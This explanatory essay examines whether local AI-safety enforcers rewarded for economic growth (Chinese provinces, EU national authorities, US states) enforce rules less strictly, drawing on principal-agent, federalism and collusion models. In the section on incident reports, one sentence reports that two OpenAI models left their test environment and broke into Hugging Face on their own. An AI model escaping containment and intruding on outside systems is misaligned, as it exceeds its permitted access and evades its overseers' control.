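# Delegating AI safety enforcement to local authorities rewarded for growth

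## What does it mean to leave AI safety enforcement to local authorities?

In April 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other central agencies published rules on the ethics review of AI projects. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an English translation. A company developing a listed high-risk type of system needs a second review by outside experts, and most companies must apply to a department of their provincial government for that review. Only centrally owned enterprises and institutions attached to central bodies apply to a ministry in Beijing.

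A provincial government that enforces AI safety rules usually also wants AI companies to settle and grow on its territory. Long before AI, central authorities wrote safety rules for mines and factories and left provinces, states or cities to apply them, because local officials live near the firms and the centre has too few inspectors. China and the European Union both rely on a version of this arrangement for AI, while in the United States the states do much of the work on their own initiative. In all three, the officials who apply the rules may benefit from the investment and output of the firms they supervise. Much of the evidence on whether and when this makes officials less strict comes from older industries.

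"Local enforcer" means any province, city, US state or EU member state, or one of its agencies, that applies rules to AI firms. A national regulator in the EU has roughly the same relationship to Brussels as a Chinese province has to Beijing, though "local" is a stretch for Germany or France. The regulator and the province both enforce rules written by a higher authority on firms that employ people and pay taxes in their territory.

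### Four jobs, several levels of government

Regulation involves at least four jobs: writing rules, licensing, inspecting and punishing. Licensing requires firms to get approval before they start a project or sell a product. Inspectors read documents, visit premises or test systems to find out whether firms comply. Punishment means fines or orders to stop for firms that do not. One level of government seldom does all four jobs, so "leaving enforcement to local authorities" is a matter of degree.

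| | China | US states (example: California's law on frontier AI) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Central ministries; provinces may add detailed rules | State legislature | European Parliament and Council |
| Licensing | Provincial departments organise the second ethics review for most firms; local internet regulators take in safety filings | No prior approval of models | Assessment bodies that national authorities appoint; the Commission for some systems |
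| Inspecting | Provincial departments on their territory, ministries in their industries | Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Punishing | Authorities with powers under national cybersecurity, data and science laws | Attorney General | National authorities, under penalties each country sets; the Commission for general-purpose models |
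| How the enforcer is rewarded | Promotion by superiors | Election | National tax revenue, and a budget the national government sets |

Some of these cells are simplified. The Chinese review is a licence only in a loose sense, because the company's own ethics committee makes the final decision, based on the experts' opinion. The measures also set no fines themselves and refer to other national laws for penalties.

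The United States has no central AI safety rule for local authorities to enforce. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues) reports that Congress failed in 2025 to impose a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, a few months before California enacted its own AI safety law. The state legislature wrote that law, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. A state's wish for growth, if it has any influence, can therefore affect both the text of the law and its enforcement.

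The EU divides enforcement of its AI Act by type of technology. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the products built for particular uses. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model. Since July 2026, the AI Office has also had sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

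The law requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks who holds these posts, lists Hungary's Minister for Enterprise Development as the country's market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market. In June 2026, Ireland's enterprise minister was the official contact point until a national AI office could be set up.

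### What there is to check

AI safety rules contain few bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Most other rules require a firm to assess, disclose, report or supervise something, and the enforcer has to find out whether it did. Sometimes the enforcer can do that by reading documents, but sometimes it needs access to the system and people who know how to test it.

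Published safety frameworks are the easiest to check, at least on the surface. California requires one from any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside auditors and protects its unreleased models from theft. A clerk can confirm in an afternoon that it is on the company's website and covers these topics. But the law also requires the company to follow the framework, which a clerk cannot confirm by reading it. It can be hard to check even whether a company meets the thresholds. Its revenue appears in its accounts, but outsiders mostly have to estimate how much computation it used.

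Incident reports have a similar weakness. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. An official can compare the discovery date with the report date, but has no dates to compare if nobody reports the incident. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

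To begin an ethics review in China, the applicant submits a project plan, a risk assessment with an emergency plan, and a signed commitment to behave ethically. Reviewers can answer some of the required questions from these documents, such as whether the developer keeps logs and has a monitoring plan, but not others, such as whether the model stays robust in extreme situations or under deliberate interference. Experts appointed by the province then have 30 days to judge whether the first review was compliant and reasonable, and they can do much of this without examining the AI system itself.

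Safety assessments raise the same difficulty at a higher technical level. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that in China, services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and assess their risks. If the enforcer receives the firm's own results, it has to rerun the tests, or run different ones, to confirm them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter in which three civil-society groups argue that the most demanding European duties rest on companies' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

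Inspectors can check some labels on AI-generated content without technical tools, but not others. Anyone can see whether a deepfake carries a visible notice. European rules also require a machine-readable mark in synthetic images, audio, video and text. An inspector needs detection software to find this mark, and has to run tests to learn whether it survives cropping or compression.

Human oversight is even harder to check. Chinese rules for ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms require that a person can override the algorithm, according to Geopolitechs. An inspector can confirm from the manual that an override exists, but has to run a trial, preferably on a busy evening, to find out whether the person at the desk has the time and information to use it.

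### What the enforcer gains from growth

A growth reward is anything an official or a government gains from local investment and output. It can be career advancement for an individual official, revenue for the treasury, or votes for a politician facing election.

Career incentives matter most where superiors decide promotions, as they do in China. *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin of the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints an April 2026 notice from the Communist Party's discipline commission about a former deputy mayor of Chongqing. According to the notice, while Party secretary of the city of Zibo between 2019 and 2022, the official pushed through an investment-promotion scheme without any assessment, in order to show achievements early and fast, and left the city with heavy new debts. The Party expelled the official for this and other offences. The case shows that the Party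 itself recognises the incentive, but it concerns finance rather than safety, and a single case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Chinese officials can also earn rewards for the review work itself. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes a pilot programme that the industry ministry ran from June to November 2026. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews, and the ministry promised recognition, preferential policies and funding to regions that performed well. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) adds that the pilot would begin in provinces that host national pilot zones for the AI industry, so the same provinces were promoting the industry and reviewing it. These rewards are not in themselves rewards for growth, and their effect on strictness depends on what the ministry counts as good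 performance, since a province can complete three reviews carefully or quickly.

Tax revenue gives a government a reason to be lenient with a company even if no individual official stands to gain. A company and its employees pay taxes where they are based, and the government that collects those taxes sets the budget of the agency that supervises the company. Fines could in principle create the opposite incentive, because a stricter agency could bring in more money. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, largely removes that incentive for the AI Office by sending the fines the office imposes on the AI systems under its supervision to the general EU budget.

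Votes are the least predictable of the three. A governor may win votes by bringing a large employer to the state, but an attorney general may also win votes by suing that company. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Those were federal races, but state officials answer to the same voters. Elections reward growth only to the extent that voters credit officials for the jobs more than they blame them for the harm.

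### Unwilling, unable, or without a rule to apply

Suppose a local enforcer has not fined any AI company in two years. The companies may have complied. If they did not, the enforcer may have the staff, powers and evidence to act but be unwilling to do so. It may instead lack capacity, which includes inspectors, technical skill and legal authority. Or the rule may be written so weakly that even a strict, well-staffed agency has little to act on. These failures all produce the same record of no fines, but they need different remedies. Hiring more inspectors, for example, will not help if the officials in charge prefer not to send them out.

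A weak rule is the easiest to recognise because it is in the text. China's ethics measures let a project skip the second review if it already goes through a registration or filing procedure that covers ethics. The industry ministry's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (MIIT, 2026) presents this exemption as a way to lighten the burden on companies. A province that never re-examines a chatbot exempt on those grounds is following its instructions. A low maximum penalty also makes a rule weak. Even if California's attorney general wins every case, the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest developers. By contrast, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover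 or €15 million.

Staff numbers and missed deadlines can show that an enforcer lacks capacity. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June 2026, nine had named both of the required kinds, twelve had only partly met the requirement and six had named none. Central bodies are short of staff too, so thin staffing is weak evidence that an enforcer is captive to local interests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to take effect.

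Officials rarely record that they are unwilling to enforce a rule, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. An agency that is short of staff should be slow with every company, and slowest where the technical work is hardest. If it mainly overlooks violations by large local employers, including ones any clerk could spot, such as a missing framework or a late report, lack of skill is not a good explanation. If enforcement picks up after new inspectors arrive, capacity was probably the constraint, but the problem was unwillingness if enforcement picks up because superiors changed what they reward while the staff and the law stayed the same.

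The categories overlap. A government that dislikes a rule can underfund the agency that applies it, and the result will look like incapacity. All 27 EU countries named their fundamental-rights authorities under the same Act, but this is weak evidence that the delay over the others was deliberate, because listing an existing ombudsman is easy, whereas a market surveillance authority may need a new law, new powers and technical staff. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that fail to name one. Naming an authority doesn't prove much about a government's will to enforce the rules, since Hungary is among the nine.

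A lack of enforcement capacity can also lead legislators to weaken the rules. EU legislators have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. In the amending regulation, they cited countries' delays in setting up their authorities as one reason. If a national agency enforces none of these duties in early 2027, it will be because the duties do not yet apply, not because the agency is unwilling or short of staff.

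Officials may be unwilling to enforce rules for reasons other than rewards for growth. A discipline notice in the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences bulletin includes a district official in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, who in 2023 admitted a company to an industrial park knowing that it did not qualify. The official may have been eager for investment, but had also been accepting banquets and entertainment from people under the district's supervision, and the notice does not show which motive explains the decision. To attribute lax enforcement to the growth reward, one would want to see enforcement vary with the reward, for example between officials in line for promotion and colleagues about to retire.

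## Why would an official rewarded for growth enforce safety rules less?

If enforcement varied with the growth reward, that would show that the reward matters, but not how. An official may neglect safety for lack of time, ignore harm to other places, fear that a company will leave, or share in what the company earns by breaking the rules. These explanations rest on different assumptions, call for different remedies, and should leave different evidence in the record. All of them concern the official's willingness to enforce the rules, not staff shortages or weak rules.

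### Effort follows the reward

An official who has to attract AI companies and also check them must divide limited time between the two jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed the standard theory of this problem, in which a principal wants several things from an agent but can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of this expect teachers to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

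A version with two tasks fits the local official. Let e₁ be effort on growth and e₂ effort on safety. Effort costs the official time, fatigue and political trouble, and the total cost is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + γe₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each additional hour on a task is harder than the last. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks get in each other's way. If it is above zero, an official who has spent the morning with investors finds the afternoon's inspection more of a burden. The official earns b₁ for each unit of growth effort and b₂ for each unit of safety effort, and chooses the amounts that make b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − C as large as possible. At that point one more unit of either effort earns exactly what it costs:

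b₁ = e₁ + γe₂

b₂ = e₂ + γe₁

Solving the two equations for safety effort gives

e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁) / (1 − γ²)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The growth reward b₁ has a minus sign in front of it, so a higher growth reward lowers safety effort even if nobody touches the reward for safety. With γ = 0.5 and a safety reward of 0.6, the numbers are:

| Growth reward (b₁) | Growth effort (e₁) | Safety effort (e₂) |
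|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

Doubling the growth reward ends safety work. This cost function is a special case chosen for easy arithmetic, but Holmstrom and Milgrom get the same effect whenever more work on one task makes the other harder.

At a growth reward of 1.2, raising the safety reward to 0.9 would bring safety effort back to 0.40, but safety is hard to measure. A year without accidents may reflect good inspectors or good luck, so a large reward for it makes the official's career depend heavily on luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk, so the best reward is smaller when the measure is noisier. For two tasks that do not interfere with each other, the best reward for each is B / (1 + rcσ²), where B is the value of the work to the principal, r the agent's dislike of risk, c the rate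 at which effort becomes harder and σ² the noise in the measure. If B, r and c all equal 1, the best reward is 1 for a perfectly measured task and 0.2 for a task with a noise of 4.

If the principal cannot measure safety at all, it can encourage safety only by cutting the growth reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an essential task is unmeasurable, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no performance pay. That result assumes the agent will do some work without a reward, out of interest or conscience. Many inspectors presumably do want to prevent accidents, but an official who works only for rewards would neglect both growth and safety under a fixed wage.

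The model so far describes an official who is short of time. Strict enforcement can also reduce growth directly, for example by delaying a product launch. Suppose the official has ample time for both tasks (γ = 0), but each unit of safety effort reduces measured growth by half a unit. Safety effort is then b₂ − 0.5b₁, which falls from 0.30 to 0.10 to 0 over the same three growth rewards. Both the busy official and the reluctant one enforce less as the growth reward rises, but they neglect different firms. The busy official neglects inspections everywhere, including at small firms that hardly matter for growth, while the reluctant official spares the companies that add most to output.

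In either case, the parts of safety work that superiors can count should weaken least. If the multitask problem applies, provinces under strong pressure to grow will have delivered the three expert reviews that China's pilot programme required, but the reviews will be superficial.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Their advice counts against Hungary's choice of its enterprise development minister as market surveillance authority, at least if superiors and voters judge that minister mostly on investment.

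### Harm that falls somewhere else

A city can refuse to enforce a good rule even if nobody's career is at stake. Suppose enforcement costs the city 10, in salaries and lost business, and prevents expected harm of 100, of which only 5 would fall inside the city. If the city enforces the rule, the country gains 90 but the city loses 5. A mayor who cares only about the welfare of the city's residents will enforce the rule only if more than a tenth of the harm would fall inside the city.

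This argument assumes that the mayor considers only the city's residents and that nobody pays the city to act. The second assumption is questionable, because the other cities stand to lose 95 and would gain from paying the city anything between 5 and 95 to enforce the rule. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, distinguishes harm that crosses a border in both directions from harm that crosses in only one. In the first case, each side can offer stricter enforcement in exchange for the same from the other. In the second, as with a river, the place downstream can offer only money. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, thinks such deals are unlikely for air pollution, because each source affects a different group of states and they have no agreed starting point on who may pollute whom. The cities also face a free-rider problem,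 because if nineteen of them each stand to lose 5, each would prefer that the other eighteen pay.

A central rule that measures only local conditions can make matters worse. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 limited the concentration of pollutants in each area's air. Revesz recounts that a state could meet the limits by encouraging its plants to build taller chimneys, which carried the smoke to neighbouring states. The country had two chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

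How much this matters for AI depends on the type of harm. Oates describes three cases. Poor drinking water hurts only the people who drink it. Greenhouse gases have the same effect regardless of where they are released. Most pollution falls in between, heaviest near the source with some drift across the border. AI harms cover the whole range. A driverless car injures people on the city's own streets, which is close to the drinking-water case. A model that helps someone write malicious software can do damage anywhere with an internet connection, and the developer's location barely predicts where. A city's share of that harm may be no larger than its share of the world's computers, far below the tenth that would make enforcement worthwhile.

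US states seem to have divided the work roughly along these lines. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most states had regulated particular uses of AI within their traditional authority, and that the case for federal rules was strongest for model development. Its reasons included national security and the federal government's growing expertise, not only spillovers.

Companies have a similar incentive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI labs, splits the pressure to race into impatience, the risk each lab imposes on everybody else, and the contest to be first. A city that hosts a lab shares the second incentive even if no other city is trying to lure the lab away.

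If enforcement is lax because the harm spills over to other places, the same agency, with the same staff and leaders, would be stricter about products that hurt residents than about products that hurt people elsewhere. Officials about to retire would enforce the rules about as strictly as those seeking promotion.

### Competing for companies that can leave

Local governments may also enforce rules less strictly because companies could move elsewhere. In the race-to-the-bottom argument, each government weakens its rules or enforcement to attract jobs and tax revenue, and all of them end up laxer than their residents would like. This can happen even when all the harm is local.

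Suppose two states compete for business worth 10 in jobs and taxes. If both are strict or both are lenient, each gets half. If only one is lenient, it gets everything. A lenient state's own residents suffer an expected harm of 3.

| | Other state strict | Other state lenient |
|---|---|---|
| This state strict | 5 | 0 |
| This state lenient | 7 | 2 |

The figures show what this state gains. A state gains 2 more by being lenient, whatever the other does, so both choose leniency and each gains 2. If both had stayed strict, each would have gained 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to Kirsten Engel, a law professor, legal scholars had traditionally based their belief in a race to the bottom on it.

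Revesz challenged that belief in 1992 and restated the case in 1997. He argued that states competing for industry are selling the right to locate there, and asked why competition between sellers, which is good for most products, should be bad for this one. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) supports this argument with a formal model in which many small jurisdictions each choose a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality. Capital goes where it earns most and raises wages there, so a stricter standard lowers wages by driving some capital away. Residents get both the cleaner air and the lower wages, so they vote for the standard at which a little more clean air is worth exactly the wages it costs. They also set the net tax on capital at zero, so companies pay only for the roads and police they use, and the jurisdiction loses no surplus revenue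 when a company leaves. Under these conditions, the local choices are also the best ones for society.

The game ends so differently from Oates and Schwab's model because the business is worth 10 to whichever state attracts it. In their model, competition has already eliminated any such gain, and one more unit of investment brings residents no net benefit. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a company leaves its host with a surplus worth competing for.

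The reply depends on several further conditions, most of which Revesz acknowledges. Standards become too lax if a state taxes capital on balance, because every departing company takes revenue away, and too strict if the state subsidises capital on balance. A company with market power can extract a standard that is too lax, while a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. Increasing returns to scale, where large producers have lower unit costs, can push the result either way. Revesz concludes that competition sometimes produces the wrong standards, but that nobody has shown they are usually too lax, so competition cannot justify national minimum standards across the board. A national rule would not end the competition, since states could still offer tax breaks or relax some other rule.

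Daniel Esty, another legal scholar, objected that states behave strategically, unlike the many small sellers in a competitive market. Engel replied that the efficiency claims had little empirical basis. Peter Swire distinguished a race to laxity from a race to undesirability. The distinction is useful because competition can loosen rules without making people worse off. In 2001, Oates reviewed the American evidence on pollution and found little support for a race to the bottom.

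Oates and Schwab also assume that officials want what their residents want, and a growth reward breaks that assumption. An official who wins promotion by attracting investment gains something from each new company that residents do not. The official can attract companies by enforcing safety rules leniently, but one with a full treasury can offer land and subsidies instead. Safety is most at risk where money is short or a higher government restricts subsidies, because lenient enforcement costs the budget nothing.

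This literature is mostly about setting standards in public. When the central government writes the rule and local authorities only enforce it, they have to compete by quietly enforcing it less strictly. A company knows how often inspectors come, but its neighbours probably don't, so they can hardly vote against lax enforcement. The argument that competition between local authorities is efficient therefore looks weaker for enforcement than for legislation.

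AI companies and their investors talk about leaving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case against safety rules, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Such a warning is easy to make, and a company that would never move has the same reason to make it, but it may still influence regulators. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, argues that technology companies in both the United States and China discipline their regulators by exploiting local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions.

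If competition between local governments for investment is the cause, officials should be more lenient toward companies that can move, and should become more lenient after a neighbouring government relaxes its own enforcement. Lax enforcement at an operating coal mine needs another explanation because the coal seam can't move, although the owner may still be able to make its next investment elsewhere.

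### Hiding what the inspector found

An official can also discover a violation and keep quiet about it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal who sees little, a supervisor who sees more, and an agent who does the work. In one example, a supervisor samples the pieces a worker has made and counts the faulty ones. If the supervisor earns a fixed salary and no side payments are possible, the supervisor loses nothing by reporting honestly, and the principal learns the truth cheaply. But the worker loses money for every reported fault, so if hidden payments are possible, the two can agree on a clean report and split what they save. If the principal can see only that the pieces arrived, the reports then become worthless and there is no point in employing the supervisor.

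Tirole expected most of these payments to be something other than money, such as favours or a job for a relative. Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep. Tirole thought this helps explain why some organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post.

*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) models a Chinese local government as the supervisor and a mining company as the agent. The company can mine coal safely or use a cheaper, more dangerous method. It needs the local government's permission to use the dangerous method, which it obtains with a bribe. The local government also keeps a share of the tax on output. If an accident happens and is discovered, the company pays a fine and the official loses all future benefits of the post.

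In an invented example, the dangerous method raises tax revenue by 20, of which the local government keeps 10%, and the company adds a bribe of 1, so the local side gains 3. There is a 10% chance of an accident, an accident has a 50% chance of coming to light, and exposure means a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 5 and the official refuses. If the local share of revenue rises to 40%, the gain is 9 and the official accepts. If newspapers or outside inspectors then make exposure certain, the expected loss doubles to 10 and the official refuses again. Jia and Nie derive the same pattern in general form, with collusion becoming more likely as the local revenue share rises and less likely as media attention increases. Their published article, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), links decentralisation to higher death rates in mines.

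Some officials would take a bribe even in a region with no growth, so a bribe is not itself a reward for growth. But the local share of tax revenue is, and in the example it leads the official to accept a bribe they would otherwise refuse. The central government may even tolerate the arrangement. In the model in *Collusion and Economic Growth* (Nie and Li, 2013), the "bad" technology brings faster growth and more accidents, and the central government allows collusion when stopping it would cost too much.

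Officials and the firms they regulate also both have reason to hide an accident. In July 2001 a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan, a county in southern China, and local officials helped the mine's owner cover it up. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years. Heavier punishment makes officials more reluctant to collude with firms, but it also gives those who already do more reason to hide accidents.

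Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a variant in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. The supervisor then has nothing to report, so no false report is needed, and an investigator looking for suppressed findings would find none.

If local officials collude with a company, they should report fewer violations there than outsiders find. The gap should be widest where officials and managers have known each other longest. An official who merely lacks time or fears losing a company may instead report violations accurately and then impose a small fine.

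### When a growth reward does no harm

None of these mechanisms is inevitable. If 60 of the 100 units of harm in the city example fell inside the city, the city would gain a net 50 units from enforcement, and residents who could see the danger would probably demand it. They may also demand protection against harm in the distant future. Oates points out that known future damage lowers property prices today, so homeowners lose money long before the damage happens. But a flaw in an AI model that nobody has found yet does not lower house prices.

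Fear of a career-ending accident can also motivate an official to enforce safety rules. Suppose one unit of safety effort lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point, and the official values the career at 60. Even without a safety reward, fear then provides an incentive of 0.6 per unit of effort, equal to the safety reward in the table above. If only half of all accidents come to light, the incentive falls to 0.3, and the official stops making any safety effort once the growth reward reaches 0.6. An official who spends about three years in a post, as the former Party secretary of Zibo did, may also have left before the damage appears.

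Finally, companies may want to be in a place with a reputation for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Well-chosen standards for both the creator and the specialists can raise safety and performance above their unregulated levels, because the standards commit everyone to making the effort. A weak standard for the specialists alone can backfire. An official who understood this would have a reason to be strict to promote growth. In the version of the two-task model where the official has ample time, suppose each unit of safety effort adds half a unit to growth instead of subtracting half a unit. Safety effort then rises from 0.9 to 1.1 to 1.2 as the growth reward goes up, instead of collapsing as it did before. Whether investors value strict enforcement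 this much is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between medical software and chatbots.

### What is different about AI

AI probably makes the multitask problem worse. Tax revenue and new jobs are still easy to count, but a local department can hardly measure whether its reviews have made a model safer. Mine safety is easier to measure because inspectors have gas readings and yearly death counts. Dangerous AI failures may be rare, and when one happens it is difficult to say which official should have prevented it.

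Spillovers also look worse, more so for the models than for products such as cars, but the effects of strict rules spread too. A contributor to *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that a lab cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state, so a change it makes for one state reaches users everywhere. Much of the cost of a strict rule then falls on outsiders as well. If the city in the earlier example bore only 2 of the enforcement cost of 10, it would gain 3 by enforcing, even though 95% of the benefit still went elsewhere. In such a case, a city might also enforce a rule that costs the country more than it is worth. A city would tend to enforce too little if outsiders bear a larger share of the harm than of the cost, and too much if they bear a larger share of the cost.

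The effect on competition between local authorities for companies is harder to predict. A software company can register an office elsewhere more easily than a steelworks can move its furnaces, but its researchers have settled lives where they are, and its data centres need land and electricity. Officials can attract a company with leniency only if the rule depends on where the company is based, because moving does not exempt it from a rule that applies wherever it has customers.

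Several of the conditions behind Revesz's reply fail for AI, but this does not settle whether local enforcement would be too lax or too strict. Thierer, who writes for the think tank R Street, says in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that AI systems have strong economies of scale and network effects, which make them more useful as more people use them. He uses this to argue against a patchwork of state laws, but it also makes the model of Oates and Schwab, which assumes constant returns, a poor guide to the industry. The model also assumes small, passive jurisdictions, whereas Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, examines how countries and companies use regulation strategically to protect their interests. A large developer might extract leniency from a small state, and a state with many customers might insist on rules that the developer dislikes.

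AI may strengthen collusion less than it strengthens the other mechanisms. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide information that the principal lacks, but a provincial department that reads a company's own risk assessment may have discovered nothing to hide. Large AI developers also attract national and foreign reporters, security researchers and competitors, who make collusion more likely to be exposed. Bac and Kucuksenel's variant, in which the supervisor agrees not to investigate, is a greater worry because an agreement not to test a model looks much like an inability to test it. Smaller companies that use AI in factories or hospitals attract less attention, so coal mines may be a better comparison for them.

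### Predictions that evidence could refute

- If growth rewards matter, enforcement will change soon after the rewards do.
- If effort follows measurement, authorities under strong pressure to grow will complete the required number of reviews and inspections, but they will find fewer problems in each than outside experts do in the same cases.
- If spillovers matter, a single agency will act faster against AI products that injure its own residents than against equally dangerous ones that injure people elsewhere, and officials near retirement will show the same difference.
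- If competition matters, companies that could escape a rule by moving will get gentler treatment than equally large companies that could not. The difference will grow where a higher government limits subsidies.
- If officials collude, unannounced inspections from outside will uncover violations that local reports left out, most often where officials and managers have long-standing ties.
- If a reputation for safety attracts investment, strict authorities will keep their AI companies and gain new ones, especially in products whose buyers ask for proof of safety.

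## Are Chinese officials really promoted for growth?

Promotion is the reward for growth that scholars discuss most in China. According to the promotion tournament theory, the Communist Party promotes the leaders whose provinces, cities and counties outgrow those of their peers, so ambitious officials put growth first. If the theory is wrong, one of the main reasons to expect lenient enforcement in China disappears, though officials could still be lenient to gain tax revenue or bribes.

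Researchers have tested the theory since the 1990s, with conflicting results. The evidence is strongest for county leaders and weak for provincial ones. That matters for AI because provincial departments organise most of the second ethics reviews.

### How superiors score an official

The scoring starts with a growth target. Beijing sets one for the country each year, and provinces and cities then set their own. *Growth at the Margin* (Kefan Chen, 2025) describes months of negotiation in which lower governments draft their annual reports, superiors comment on the drafts, and the local people's congress approves the result. Each level tends to aim higher than the one above it, to show ambition. Provincial targets are frequently 10–30% above the national figure, and city targets are typically two or three percentage points above their province's. If Beijing aimed for 7%, a province might promise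 8% and one of its cities 10% or 11%. A mayor could then miss the city's target even if the city grew faster than the national target.

Growth is one item on a longer list. The Party's Central Organisation Department issues general rules, and the Party committee at each level evaluates the leaders one level down, with its own choice of items and weights. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, describe the scorecard that the city of Wenzhou used for county leaders in 2006:

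| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| GDP and its growth | 9 |
| Fiscal revenue and its growth | 9 |
| Fixed investment and its growth | 6 |
| Other economic items | 28 |
| Social stability | 7 |
| Public health | 5 |
| Birth control | 5 |
| Other political and social items | 31 |

GDP accounts for only 9 of the 100 points, but economic items together account for 52, and a growing economy makes several of them easier to achieve. In the same year, Cangzhou, a city in northern China, gave 8.3 points to each of six economic targets and 2.7 to each of eighteen political and social targets, including environmental protection. A county leader there could earn about three times as many points for GDP as for environmental protection.

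A target's points do not fully show how much it matters, because some targets are compulsory in practice. Targets are usually divided into hard ones, which are binding and measurable, and soft ones, which are neither, according to a December 2024 article in The Diplomat. Failing a veto target cancels an official's other achievements, even 95 points on everything else. GDP growth was the most important hard target, and it often became a veto target.

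O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, studied how local officials decide which central policies they can safely ignore. Officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, all of which superiors could count. They ignored policies against excessive levies and coercion, which were harder to measure. O'Brien and Li trace this to the way the Party manages its officials, including the rule that each level answers to the one directly above it. The county, rather than Beijing or the villagers, evaluated township leaders. The multitask problem predicts this neglect, but officials probably also ignored the rules against coercion because coercion helped them collect taxes.

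At the end of the year each leader receives one of four grades, from "excellent" to "incompetent". In 2021 Gansu, a province in the north-west, rated 98.92% of its 2,038 leading officials "excellent" or "competent", so failing grades can hardly decide who is promoted. Those rated "excellent" came mainly from cities and counties with strong economies, and the province promised money and better promotion prospects to officials who earned that grade three years running. Su and Tao nevertheless doubt that scores decide careers. Party rules treat evaluation and promotion as separate procedures, work achievement is only one of five criteria, and the final grade depends on the opinions of superiors, colleagues and subordinates. Researchers have to look at officials' careers to find out what superiors reward, because a scorecard shows only what superiors say they want.

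### The evidence from careers

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, provided the best-known evidence for the tournament. They followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and sorted what happened to them into three outcomes: losing the post, moving sideways or moving up. They then used an ordered probit, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, to estimate how growth shifted a leader's chances, after allowing for age, education, time in office and experience in the central government. Leaders with faster growth were more likely to move up and less likely to lose their posts. By January 2022 the article had almost 9,000 citations in English and Chinese, according to Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does Performance Competition Impact China’s Leadership Behaviour?*

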